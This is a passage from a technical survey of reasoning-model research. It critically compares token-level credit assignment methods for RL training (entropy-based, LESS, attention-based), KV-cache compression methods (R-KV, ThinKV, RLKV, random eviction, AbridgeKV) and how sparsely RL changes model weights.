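| In one wrong answer and no correct one | −0.58 | −0.10 |

High-entropy tokens keep their full advantage under LESS. The paper says LESS amplifies passages that occur only in correct answers, but its published rule never gives a passage more credit than GRPO would. The rule reduces credit for most low-entropy text, but not for passages that recur only in correct answers or only in incorrect ones. This makes LESS closer to training on forking tokens than the paper's argument suggests, and both approaches could be right about which text should get less weight.

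LESS had a higher average score than GRPO, KL-Cov and training on forking tokens for all three Qwen2.5 models tested, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. It averaged 47.7% with the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Answers were limited to 3,000 tokens. Exact repetition of a passage should be rarer in longer traces, so the method would have fewer repeated passages to use.

### Entropy as a limit on credit

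Part of the disagreement comes from treating entropy as a measure of importance, when it only sets an upper limit on it. The average chance of success before a token already includes that token, in proportion to its probability $p$, so its ideal credit $A$ can't be larger than the probability of choosing something else:

$$|A| \le 1 - p$$

A token with a probability of 0.99 can change the chance of success by at most one percentage point relative to the probability-weighted average over the possible next tokens, while a token with a probability of 0.5 can change it by up to 50 points. This supports leaving high-probability tokens out of the training update, because there is little credit to assign to them.

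A token can have high entropy without being important. If a model is equally likely to write "so", "thus" or "hence" and then continues in the same way, the entropy is 1.10 nats, but the choice of word should get no credit. Such cases are probably common. If a fifth of all tokens are forks, most sentences contain several, yet fewer than 2% of the steps that Du and colleagues tested clearly shifted the answer. They tested steps rather than individual tokens, but the result still suggests that most forks have little effect on the answer.

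Selecting tokens by entropy can also exclude one that matters. Suppose a model is 99% sure that the next digit is 8 but writes 7, and the mistake ruins the answer. The entropy at that position is only 0.06 nats, so training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy would leave the 7 out. But the 7 had a probability of 0.01, so it could be responsible for almost any share of the failure. Its surprisal, $-\ln p$, is 4.6 nats, which is high enough to flag it. However, surprisal can also flag tokens that don't matter, since a rare synonym is just as surprising as a rare mistake. Neither measure includes information about what happens later in the trace, which attention-based methods try to add.

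### Which models the evidence covers

Entropy collapse is well established. *DAPO* and the studies by Cui, Jin and Hao all report it, and Cui and colleagues observed it in four model families. The effects of the clipping limits are also consistent across studies. But the evidence on which tokens to train on, and on how much accuracy improves when entropy stays high, comes almost entirely from Qwen models.

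| Finding | Models tested |
| --- | --- |
| Training on the top 20% of tokens | Qwen3 base models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with a weak test on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Clip-Higher, as introduced in *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, as introduced | Qwen2.5 at 7 and 32 billion |
| Positive advantages drive the collapse | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B |
| STEER | Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B |
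| LESS | Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion |

Most of these experiments also used the same 17,000 mathematics problems, compiled for *DAPO*. A quirk of the Qwen models or of this dataset could therefore recur across studies and look like independent confirmation. The main experiments start from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning for reasoning, and none trained a model larger than 32 billion parameters. Hao and colleagues also name long agent tasks with many actions as untested. In those tasks, the uncertain choices may be about which tool to use or which file to open, and words like "however" may rarely mark them.

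## Attention patterns as a training signal

Attention weights, unlike entropy, show how much the rest of a trace draws on a token. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li et al., October 2025) uses these weights to decide which tokens get extra credit in reinforcement learning.

### Planning tokens and anchor tokens

They began with Qwen3-4B-Base's answers to GSM8K problems and computed how far back each attention head attends on average. The 30% of heads with the shortest distance became the local heads, and the 30% with the longest became the global heads. They then averaged the attention maps within each group to get $\bar{A}^{\text{loc}}$ and $\bar{A}^{\text{glob}}$.

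The first metric, windowed average attention distance, measures how far back the local heads look when the model writes token $t$:

$$\mathrm{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \bar{A}^{\text{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

With $W = 10$, any distance above ten tokens counts as ten. A token in the middle of a stock phrase might put 80% of its attention on the previous token and 20% on the one before that, which gives a score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The first token of a new phrase might put 40% on the previous token and 60% on text more than ten tokens back, which gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4.

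The second metric, future attention influence, is the average attention that token $s$ receives from the global heads later on:

$$\mathrm{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)} \bar{A}^{\text{glob}}_{t,s}$$

In the training experiments, $\mathcal{T}(s)$ covers the positions from 10 to 100 tokens after $s$. Li and colleagues call high-scoring tokens "anchors". Anchors often carry a definition or an intermediate result that later text returns to.

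The two metrics tend to peak together. The model attends far back, writes a token that opens the next phrase (a "preplan" token), and writes an anchor then or just afterwards. On 70 problems, 53% of anchor peaks coincided with or followed a peak in look-back distance, compared with 37% for random positions, so nearly half of the anchors don't fit the pattern. Token entropy was also higher at look-back peaks, at 0.36 against an average of 0.24.

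Li and colleagues cite *Thought Anchors* and recomputed future attention influence using its receiver heads, which concentrate attention on a few earlier sentences. About 61% of the peaks from receiver heads matched peaks from the global heads, compared with 22% by chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72% and 24%. Some agreement is expected because both methods favour heads that attend far back and may pick some of the same ones. This agreement also doesn't show that either set of heads finds the steps that change the answer, since receiver-head scores agreed only weakly with resampling in *Thought Anchors*.

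### Replacing an anchor token

To test whether anchors influence what follows, the researchers replaced single tokens with other likely tokens and let the model continue. They then measured the overlap in content words between the new and original continuations, dividing the number of shared words by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 0.534 after changes at high-influence positions and 0.631 at low-influence ones. It was lower at the high-influence positions in 87% of trials.

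One problem asks how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days. The model's answer begins "To determine how much Terry spends", and "much" is an anchor. Changing "much" to "many" led the model to count packs of yogurt instead of working out a unit price, although it still reached $75. Changing it to "long" made the model work out how many days of yogurt $50 would buy. Changing "over 30 days" to "in 30 days" left the rest of the answer the same.

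The example also shows a weakness in the test. "In" means the same as "over" here, while "long" turns the sentence into a different question, so part of the difference may come from the replacement words rather than their positions. Another weakness is that the score measures changes in wording, which can be large even when the answer stays the same.

### From attention maps to advantages

The training method multiplies the GRPO advantage of selected tokens by 1.5 and leaves the others alone. If two of eight answers are correct, a selected token in a correct answer gets +2.60 instead of +1.73, and one in a wrong answer gets −0.87 instead of −0.58. There are three ways of selecting tokens:

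- Local-chunk credit selects the 40% of tokens where the look-back distance changes most from one token to the next, which should mark the start of a phrase.
- Global-anchor credit selects the 40% with the highest future attention influence.
- Coupled rhythm credit starts from the anchors. If the words just before an anchor largely determine it, part of its bonus moves to the preplan token that introduced it, where the model had more choice.

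The fast attention code used for generation and training never stores the full attention maps, which have about 67 million entries per head for 8,192 tokens. Li and colleagues therefore keep a second copy of the model that runs ordinary attention. Once an answer is complete, this copy processes the prompt and answer in a single forward pass and saves the maps from five layers in the middle third of the network. This adds only 2.0% to 3.3% to the time of a training step, because generating the answer takes hundreds or thousands of passes. The second copy also requires additional memory.

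### Results against random and high-entropy tokens

The most useful controls give the same bonus to random tokens or to high-entropy tokens. In the table's Countdown task, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and the mathematics columns average five benchmarks. The token counts are length limits, and all other figures are percentages.

| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown, 4B | ZebraLogic, 4B | Mathematics, 4B, 1,024 tokens | Mathematics, 4B, 8,192 tokens | Mathematics, 8B, 1,024 tokens |
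| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 83.9 | 37.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 89.3 | 37.1 | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| High entropy | 57.7 | 90.3 | 37.2 | 44.5 | 40.1 |
| Local-chunk | 59.9 | 91.4 | 38.6 | 47.2 | 41.3 |
| Global-anchor | 60.4 | 93.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 | 42.1 |
| Coupled rhythm | 63.1 | 93.5 | 39.2 | 47.3 | 43.2 |

Attention-based credit beats both controls in every column. But crediting random tokens produces more than half of the gain on ZebraLogic, so a comparison with GRPO alone would overstate what attention adds. On mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter model, training only on high-entropy tokens, as Wang and colleagues proposed, scored 40.9%. The best of the other methods tested, which uses a language model to grade the reasoning, scored 41.4%.

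The choice of heads and layers strongly affects the results. With the 4-billion-parameter model, averaging all heads instead of the selected groups reduced the score from 39.2% to 36.5%, and taking maps from all layers reduced it to 35.1%. Both scores are below GRPO's 37.1%. This is fairly good evidence that sorting the heads, which is the interpretability part of the method, contributed to its performance.

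The method also has many settings to tune. With the 8-billion-parameter model, coupled credit scored 43.2% when it selected 40% of tokens, but 40.6% at 20% and 40.2% at 60%. The chosen value was the best in each reported sweep, and the sweeps used the same benchmarks as the main results, so some of the gain may come from tuning. The published training curves are running averages of peak performance, which can rise or stay flat but never fall, and the tables appear to use similar peaks. A method could look better on such a measure by making accuracy fluctuate more. The tables also don't report the spread between training runs.

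Most of these answers are also much shorter than a typical reasoning trace. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.3% on AIME 2024 under GRPO and 11.4% with coupled credit. Wang and colleagues used ordinary training on the same base model and got 33.3%, with answers averaging about 4,000 tokens. The revised paper adds one model that already reasons at length, the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose average score rose from 47.3% to 49.3%. That model was also limited to 1,024 tokens, though it normally writes over 3,000 on MATH-500.

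### Following attention to the answer

The closest thing to a second test comes from Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*. It isn't an independent replication, because the two teams overlap and many of the baseline scores are identical. Their method, FlowTracer, looks for tokens that pass information from the question to the answer, possibly through several other tokens. If $W_{ik}$ is the attention that token $k$ pays to an earlier token $i$, they compute how much of each token's influence reaches the answer, working backwards:

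$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

The reweighted links $W'_{ik}$ leaving each token add up to 1, and links to text that the answer never draws on get a weight near zero. The method then sends one unit of flow from the question along these links and gives the 1.5-fold bonus to the 40% of tokens that carry the most flow.

FlowTracer scored 43.4% on mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter model and 63.2% on Countdown, each within 0.2 points of coupled rhythm credit, but Dong and colleagues compared it only with the weaker single-signal versions. When they ran the larger model with an 8,192-token limit, the attention baseline scored 50.9%, the same as random tokens, while GRPO scored 50.3% and FlowTracer 52.5%. The advantage of simple attention scores may therefore shrink as models and answers get longer.

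The intervention tested for changes in answers rather than wording. Blocking attention to the 20% of tokens with the highest flow changed the answer to 46% of GSM8K problems, compared with 30% for random tokens and 15% for those with the lowest flow.

However, many high-flow tokens are punctuation marks and line breaks. When the researchers gave the bonus only to these tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.8%, close to the full method's 39.4%. Limiting the bonus to high-flow words and other content gave 37.6%, and GRPO scored 37.1%. One explanation is that the model uses punctuation to store a summary of the preceding clause. Another is that the end of a clause is a good place for extra credit because the next token often begins a new step. Giving the bonus to all punctuation, without using attention maps, would be a simple way to distinguish these explanations.

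### Focused and diffuse attention

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, measured how widely a token spreads its attention over earlier text. They averaged the heads in one layer and computed

$$H_t = -\frac{1}{\ln N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t} a_{t,j}\ln a_{t,j}$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is the attention from token $t$ to position $j$ and $N_t$ is the number of positions it can attend to. A score of 0 means that all the attention goes to one position, and 1 means that it is spread evenly. This attention entropy is nearly unrelated to token entropy (a correlation of −0.19). The paper calls the most focused fifth of tokens anchors, but these are not Li and colleagues' anchors, which receive a lot of attention from later text.

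The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different groups of tokens, or on all tokens with different weights:

| Tokens used in training | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| All, equally weighted | 34.4% |
| Random 20% | 33.7% |
| High token entropy only | 34.4% |
| Most focused 20% | 31.7% |
| Most diffuse 20% | 22.1% |
| All, with emphasis moving from focused to diffuse | 37.2% |
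| All, with emphasis moving from diffuse to focused | 36.9% |

Training on a random 20% of the tokens did nearly as well as training on all of them, so a method that matches full training with 20% of the tokens hasn't necessarily found the ones that matter. Training on only the most diffuse tokens was unstable, and five of eight runs collapsed. The other three averaged 35.8%, but this number is hard to use because it leaves out the runs that collapsed.

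The researchers attribute the 37.2% to focused tokens stabilizing early training, after which the model can learn from the diffuse ones. The reverse schedule did almost as well on average, which weakens this explanation. But the order mattered on AIME, where moving from focused to diffuse tokens scored 9.8% and the reverse scored 3.8%. The 2.8-point gain over equal weights held across three runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so it is better supported than most results in this area. The researchers tested only Qwen models.

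### Shorter answers and better places to branch

Attention can also help a model learn to skip redundant reasoning steps. In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that attend to the necessary steps and ignore the redundant ones while the model writes its final solution. They had three language models label the steps in answers to fairly easy questions and kept only the labels all three agreed on. The best heads gave a necessary step more attention than a redundant one in 95% of pairs in a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and in 96% of pairs in one with 7 billion.

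Training uses the three best attention heads and a reward that favours short correct answers. When a correct answer has a positive advantage, steps that receive little attention get less of that advantage. A correct answer that is much longer than the others can have a negative advantage, in which case the necessary steps are not penalised.

ATTNPO cut the average answer length by 61% and raised accuracy by 7.3 points compared with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Most of that improvement came from the length reward. Training with that reward alone gave 4,046 tokens and 62.2% accuracy, while adding the attention signal gave 3,114 tokens and 61.8%. For the larger model, adding the signal reduced the length from 4,233 to 2,922 tokens and accuracy from 73.7% to 73.1%. The shorter answers are useful, but a stronger length penalty would also shorten answers, and the comparison doesn't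 show how much that would lower accuracy.

A signal used to assign credit could become unreliable as training changes the model. Nie and colleagues found that the attention heads separated the two kinds of step about as well after 500 and 1,000 training steps as they had before. That training used only the length reward, so the result doesn't cover training in which the heads guide the updates.

In *Attention as a Compass*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used attention to choose where to resample. Their method, AttnRL, scores each step by the total attention it receives from steps at least four places later, using the head that gives the highest total. *Thought Anchors*, which they cite as a motivation, also ignores attention from the nearest few steps. AttnRL then takes the top fifth of steps by score and writes new continuations from the two earliest.

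The fairest comparison is with TreeRL, which branches where token entropy is highest. Using attention instead to choose where to branch raised the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.1% to 56.3%. Choosing problems by difficulty and keeping training batches full of useful examples raised it further to 57.2%, compared with 55.0% for GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 68.7%, compared with 66.3% for GRPO.

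Some of the 1.2-point gain may come from branching earlier. The score adds up attention from all later steps, which favours early steps, and the method then picks the earliest of the top-scoring steps. Liu and colleagues also found that blocking attention to an early step hurt accuracy more than blocking attention to a late one. A comparison with branching at random early steps would show how much of the gain comes from using attention.

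The methods above all use attention to adjust how credit is assigned. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) instead trains the attention itself, in models that reason about images. For correct answers, it adds a term to the GRPO loss that trains certain heads to attend to the part of the image the text is describing. This requires images with the relevant regions already marked, and written mathematics problems have no obvious equivalent to those regions.

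## Attention analysis and compression of the key-value cache

Attention patterns can help with running a model as well as training it, because they can indicate which cached keys and values the model may not need. Steering and early stopping keep the cache small by shortening the text the model generates. Cache compression instead deletes or shrinks the keys and values stored for that text.

### How large the cache gets

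Each token takes up

$$2 \times L \times H_{\text{kv}} \times d \times b \ \text{ bytes}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H_{\text{kv}}$ the number of key-value heads, $d$ the length of a key or value vector and $b$ the number of bytes per number. The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, vectors of length 128 and 2 bytes per number, which comes to 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kB per token. A trace of 32,768 tokens needs 4.5 GiB. It would need 18 GiB if the model's 32 query heads did not already share those 8 key-value heads.

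One such trace fits easily on a large GPU. But a GPU has to read the model's weights at every step whether it is writing one answer or a hundred, so serving is efficient only when many answers run together. The cache limits how many fit. In *ThinKV*, Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues (2025) could fit only 13 traces of 32,000 tokens from the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama on an 80 GB GPU.

Several methods reduce the load of the key-value cache. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. Selection keeps every entry but reads only some at each step, so memory still grows with the trace. Eviction permanently deletes entries once the cache reaches a set budget. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) lists irrecoverable loss of information as eviction's main risk.

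### From long prompts to long outputs

The best-known eviction methods use attention as a general heuristic for choosing which tokens to keep, and do not depend on any finding about reasoning. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV compresses a long prompt once, before the model starts to answer, and keeps the tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most. This works for a question about a long document, but a mathematics question may have 200 tokens and lead to 10,000 tokens of reasoning, so even deleting the whole prompt would save only 2% of the cache.

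Researchers can repeat SnapKV's procedure while the model generates its answer, but compressing a 16,000-token trace every 128 tokens requires about 125 rounds of deletion. Each round deletes tokens based on past attention, so it may remove an intermediate result that the model would use thousands of tokens later. *RoCoKV* (2026) notes that removing the wrong tokens can also send the model into repetitive loops.

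### Repetition in reasoning traces

*R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that reasoning models repeat themselves. Distilled R1 models wrote 8 to 14 times as many tokens as the reference solutions, and repeated words and word pairs 5 to 7 times as often. Attention scores are a poor basis for choosing which of these tokens to keep in the cache, because repeated text attends strongly to its earlier copies. In a problem about students leaving class early, SnapKV filled much of its cache with repeated statements of the same conclusion.

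R-KV subtracts a penalty for redundancy from the attention score:

$$Z_i = \lambda I_i - (1-\lambda) R_i$$

Here $I_i$ is the attention that token $i$ receives from the last eight tokens, $R_i$ measures how similar its key is to the other keys in the cache, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If a repeated token has $I = 0.010$ and $R = 0.0013$, and a more distinctive one has $I = 0.007$ and $R = 0.0008$, their scores are −0.00017 and −0.00002. R-KV therefore keeps the distinctive token, although it receives less attention. The method reduces the penalty when the similar tokens are recent, so that the newest copies tend to stay in the cache.

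| Model | Benchmark | Share of cache kept | Full cache | R-KV | SnapKV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | AIME 2024 | 10% | 49.8% | 51.6% | 26.0% |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | MATH-500 | 34% | 82.4% | 81.3% | 74.4% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | AIME 2024 | 25% | 65.7% | 64.3% | 52.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | MATH-500 | 54% | 94.6% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

The headline claim of near-full accuracy with 10% of the cache comes from the first row. The other combinations needed between a quarter and half of the cache. With 10% of the cache and outputs of 16,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter Llama generated 6.6 times as many tokens per second, mainly because the GPU could hold 271 answers at once instead of 30. For a single answer, generation with a 1,024-token budget was only 17% faster. SnapKV was just as fast at the same budgets, so the redundancy score helps accuracy but not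 speed.

### Thought types in attention sparsity

ThinKV uses interpretability more directly. Ramachandran and colleagues measured attention sparsity, the share of attention weights that are negligible next to the largest one. In some layers, sparsity clustered around three levels as the model wrote. They checked which keywords appeared at each level and matched the sparsest attention to transitions (doubt and backtracking), the middle level to general reasoning, and the least sparse attention to execution, such as calculating or writing code.

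*ThinKV* then applied two measurements from *Thought Anchors* to GPT-OSS-20B. Reasoning segments had the highest counterfactual importance, followed by execution and then transitions, although a few transitions mattered a great deal, and removing those made the model loop. *Thought Anchors*, by contrast, had ranked uncertainty and backtracking above computation. The studies used different models, and *ThinKV* measured segments of 100 tokens or more instead of single sentences, so it may miss the importance of a brief expression of doubt within a longer segment. *ThinKV* also blocked attention to earlier segments and found that each transition reduced the influence of the preceding text.

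Based on these results, ThinKV classifies each block of 128 tokens by its sparsity and stores transition blocks at 2 bits per number and all others at 4. At each new transition, it shortens every earlier block to the next size in the series 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 tokens, so a block keeps 3% of its tokens after five transitions. Deleting blocks completely made the model loop endlessly.

With a budget of 1,024 tokens, ThinKV used less than 5% of the memory of a full cache. Accuracy dropped noticeably, although Ramachandran and colleagues call it near-lossless. On AIME, it fell from 53.3% to 50.0% for a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen and from 73.3% to 70.3% for QwQ-32B. On LiveCodeBench, it fell from 55.5% to 50.5% for QwQ-32B.

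The reported 5.8-fold throughput gain is relative to a slow version of R-KV that pauses to move the surviving entries together. Against a version that moves them in the background, the gain is 3.6-fold. With equal batches and no quantization, it is about 1.5-fold, which the researchers attribute to code that writes new tokens directly into freed slots. That code would also help other eviction methods. *AvoKV-E* (2026), which ranks entries partly by the damage from losing their value vectors, matched or beat a thought-based method at equal budgets on two models. This casts some doubt on how much the thought types add.

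### The heads that reasoning depends on

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, looked for attention heads that need the whole trace. Their method, RLKV, freezes the model's weights and gives each key-value head a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{local attention}$$

Local attention covers only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. GRPO adjusts the gates to keep answers correct, while a penalty pushes every gate towards zero. A head therefore keeps a high gate only if restricting it to local attention lowers the reward. Training used 3,000 problems that the model could already solve and took several hours on two GPUs. After training, the heads with the highest gates keep their full cache, and the others keep 80 tokens each.

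This search is causal because it selects heads by their effect on the answers. In two of three models, restricting the selected heads hurt accuracy more than restricting random heads or heads chosen for retrieving facts from long documents. Restricting the selected heads led to repetition and wrong answers, whereas restricting retrieval heads mostly made the model reason until it ran out of space. Du and colleagues did not select heads by their attention patterns, so these may not be the receiver heads of *Thought Anchors*.

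RLKV saves less memory than the eviction methods. It removed 20% to 60% of the cache with little loss, depending on the model and benchmark. On MATH-500, removing 40% made the distilled Llama 1.56 times as fast, with accuracy of 79.6% compared with 79.4% for the full cache. The headline speedup of 2.06 times came from removing 60%, which lowered accuracy to 73.8%. In a separate test, doubling the number of tokens kept by the restricted heads recovered most of that loss.

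### Why the benchmarks disagree

In December 2025, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, compared eviction methods on eight benchmarks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from R-KV's creators. For reasoning models, H2O and a version of SnapKV that keeps compressing during the answer did best, and R-KV was among the worst. The two studies share a model, a benchmark and a budget, which makes the conflict easy to see. These are results for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama on MATH-500 with 512 tokens of cache:

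| Study | Full cache | R-KV | SnapKV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cai, Xiao and colleagues | 82.4% | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 46% | 2% | 41% |

Part of the explanation is that Liu and colleagues stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens, while the R-KV paper allowed 16,384. The lower limit roughly halved the uncompressed model's score, and it especially penalizes methods that make answers longer. Liu and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which encourages repetition, and cache budgets of 128 to 512 tokens. With a budget of 128 tokens, the question alone can fill the cache.

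These conditions probably don't fully explain the difference. SnapKV still did better with a larger budget and longer outputs for a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Its benchmark score also hardly changed with the budget (42% with 128 tokens and 41% with 512), whereas it rose from 33% to 64% in the R-KV experiments. The two versions of SnapKV may therefore work quite differently.

Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026) later ran tests with longer outputs in *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, and found that R-KV beat the older SnapKV by 5.5 points on average with Qwen3-4B. Their own method, VASE, beat R-KV by another 4.4 points. It protects tokens with unusually large value vectors and chooses among the rest partly at random. Deleting the tokens with the largest value vectors cut accuracy on GSM8K to 14.3%, about 39 points lower than with random deletion, and the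 model fell into loops of self-reflection.

### Keeping the question and deleting at random

If some randomness helps, the scores used to choose which tokens to keep may matter less than their designers assumed. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses no scores. It keeps the whole prompt and deletes other tokens at random, separately in each head. The paper compared this method with SnapKV, R-KV, VASE and TriAttention, which predicts how much attention a token will receive later. In 60 comparisons at roughly fourfold compression, random deletion was significantly better in 31 and significantly worse in one.

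The researchers then gave other methods the same protection for the prompt. Each cell shows accuracy without and with it:

| Method | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SnapKV | 70.3% → 82.9% | 44.2% → 66.7% |
| R-KV | 81.0% → 81.2% | 63.6% → 65.5% |
| VASE | 80.9% → 81.2% | 56.2% → 66.4% |
| Most recent tokens only | 24.6% → 84.3% | 32.3% → 65.8% |
| Random | 45.9% → 87.4% | 43.4% → 67.8% |

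R-KV's lead over SnapKV disappears when both methods keep the question in the cache. Its redundancy penalty seems to have helped mainly by preventing the prompt from being evicted, perhaps because the prompt's tokens resemble little else in the cache. Compression still lowers the score, which was 93.9% for Qwen3-4B with the full cache.

Random deletion works because the trace is redundant, as R-KV reported. A model restates the results it is still using, and every head holds its own copy of each token. When Wang and colleagues planted a fact and kept it in only one head, the model almost never retrieved it, but with copies in several heads it almost always did. The finding that traces are redundant is therefore sound and useful, but scoring tokens to find the redundant ones adds little. Scores may still help with a fact that the model states only once, or with long programming prompts, which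 can fill half the budget. TriAttention's one significant win was on programming problems. The comparison did not include ThinKV or RLKV.

### Longer answers and weaker support

Compressing the cache can make a model's answers longer, which offsets some of the gain in speed. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) tested R-KV on MATH-500 with the cache cut to a quarter of its size. Average output rose from 3,269 to 4,538 tokens for a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen, and from 4,410 to 7,892 for the distilled Llama. R-KV's speed tests fixed the output length in advance, so they could not show this increase. If answers grew by 79%, as the Llama's did, a 6.6-fold gain in tokens per second would shrink to a 3.7-fold gain in finished answers.

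Ramachandran and colleagues found that quantization lengthened outputs by up to 5.1 times, while eviction did not lengthen them so drastically. The amount of compression probably matters more than the type. According to *RoCoKV*, a method called SkipKV counters longer outputs by deleting redundant sentences from the cache and steering the model's activations to discourage it from writing more of them.

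In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) held the written reasoning fixed and tested how much usable information from it remained after cache compression. Across ten eviction methods, answers could stay correct while the visible reasoning supported them less well. The one quantization method they tested showed this problem much less, presumably because it keeps some record of every token. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its trace would have to consider this before deploying eviction.

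### Training the model to compress its own reasoning

The methods so far alter the cache of a model that was never trained to work with gaps in it. *AbridgeKV* (Cai, Yang et al., 2026) instead trains Qwen3-4B-Base to compress its cache as it writes, while its written reasoning stays readable. After each block of 512 tokens, the model processes 256 "pause" tokens, which produce no text but can attend to the whole block. The system keeps some of the pause tokens' keys and values, 128 per layer on average, and deletes those of the block itself. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model what to store in the pause tokens, because later tokens can access the block's information only through them.

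The table compares methods on 446 competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. AbridgeKV keeps a quarter of the generated cache. LightThinker is an earlier learned method that compresses about one paragraph at a time.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the limit | Time per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full cache | 43.8% | 3.4% | 1.00 |
| AbridgeKV | 43.0% | 3.2% | 0.31 |
| R-KV, 4,096 tokens | 42.6% | 31.7% | above 1.00 |
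| R-KV, 2,048 tokens | 35.6% | 55.8% | above 1.00 |
| LightThinker | 33.3% | 5.4% | 0.70 |

At the larger budget, R-KV is about as accurate as AbridgeKV but generates 40% more tokens than the full-cache model and takes longer to finish. This version of R-KV had to keep the same tokens in every head, which may have weakened it. If random deletion also removed the same tokens from every head, that could explain why it lost 11.7 points on a subset of these problems after doing so well in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

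AbridgeKV's result came partly from measuring how much each layer depends on its cache. The researchers first trained a version that kept 128 entries in every layer, then halved one layer's entries at a time and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Halving made almost no difference in most layers, but it noticeably hurt prediction in the first layer and several in the middle. Retraining with more entries in those sensitive layers and fewer in the others raised accuracy from 41.5% to 43.0%. Attention patterns in the uncompressed model were a worse guide here. An allocation based on them gave extra entries to early layers that turned out not to need them, and it did no better than equal shares.

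Compression still loses details. When the researchers planted a four-digit number in a solution, the model recalled it in 73% of cases with AbridgeKV, compared with 98% with the full cache. Recall did not decline as more blocks followed the number. The method also requires fine-tuning on about two billion tokens, and Cai, Yang and colleagues have not tested it on a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

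### Use in serving software

Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang divide the cache into small fixed-size pages. Eviction deletes scattered tokens and leaves holes in those pages, so the program frees little memory unless it moves the remaining entries or reuses the holes. R-KV lists this as a limitation, and ThinKV addresses it with code that reuses the empty slots. RLKV avoids the problem in SGLang by storing the cache entries of its full and restricted heads in separate pools. In vLLM, random deletion served 32% to 43% more tokens per second than TriAttention because it computes no scores.

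The researchers built these integrations themselves, which shows that the methods can run in realistic software but not that companies use them. The older heuristics are a little closer to practical use. NVIDIA's open-source compression library, kvpress, already included SnapKV for compressing prompts, but Liu and colleagues had to add R-KV and compression during the answer themselves.

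## What reinforcement learning changes inside a model, and recipes built on it

Most of the methods described so far start from a model that already reasons, or change how training distributes credit. Other researchers have compared models before and after reinforcement learning to see what it changed. If the change is small and easy to locate, developers might be able to produce it with less compute.

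### A small share of the weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten published models with their earlier versions. Some of these models had learned from preferences between answers rather than from answers a program can check. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training and $n$ is their number, the share that stays the same is

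$$1 - \frac{\lVert\theta^1-\theta^0\rVert_0}{n}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that differ from zero. This share ranged from 68.5% to 96.0%. In R1-Zero it was 86%, even after about 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

The changed weights were spread over nearly every weight matrix in every layer, so developers could not train only a few layers. But different runs tended to change the same weights. In two runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% by chance.

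Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that most weights stay unchanged because of the training text rather than reinforcement learning itself. When a model learned by imitating its own correct answers, about 90% of its weights stayed the same. A preference-learning method applied to unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

### How much of this is rounding

Models usually run on bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with GRPO and found that about 99% of the 16-bit values stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step.

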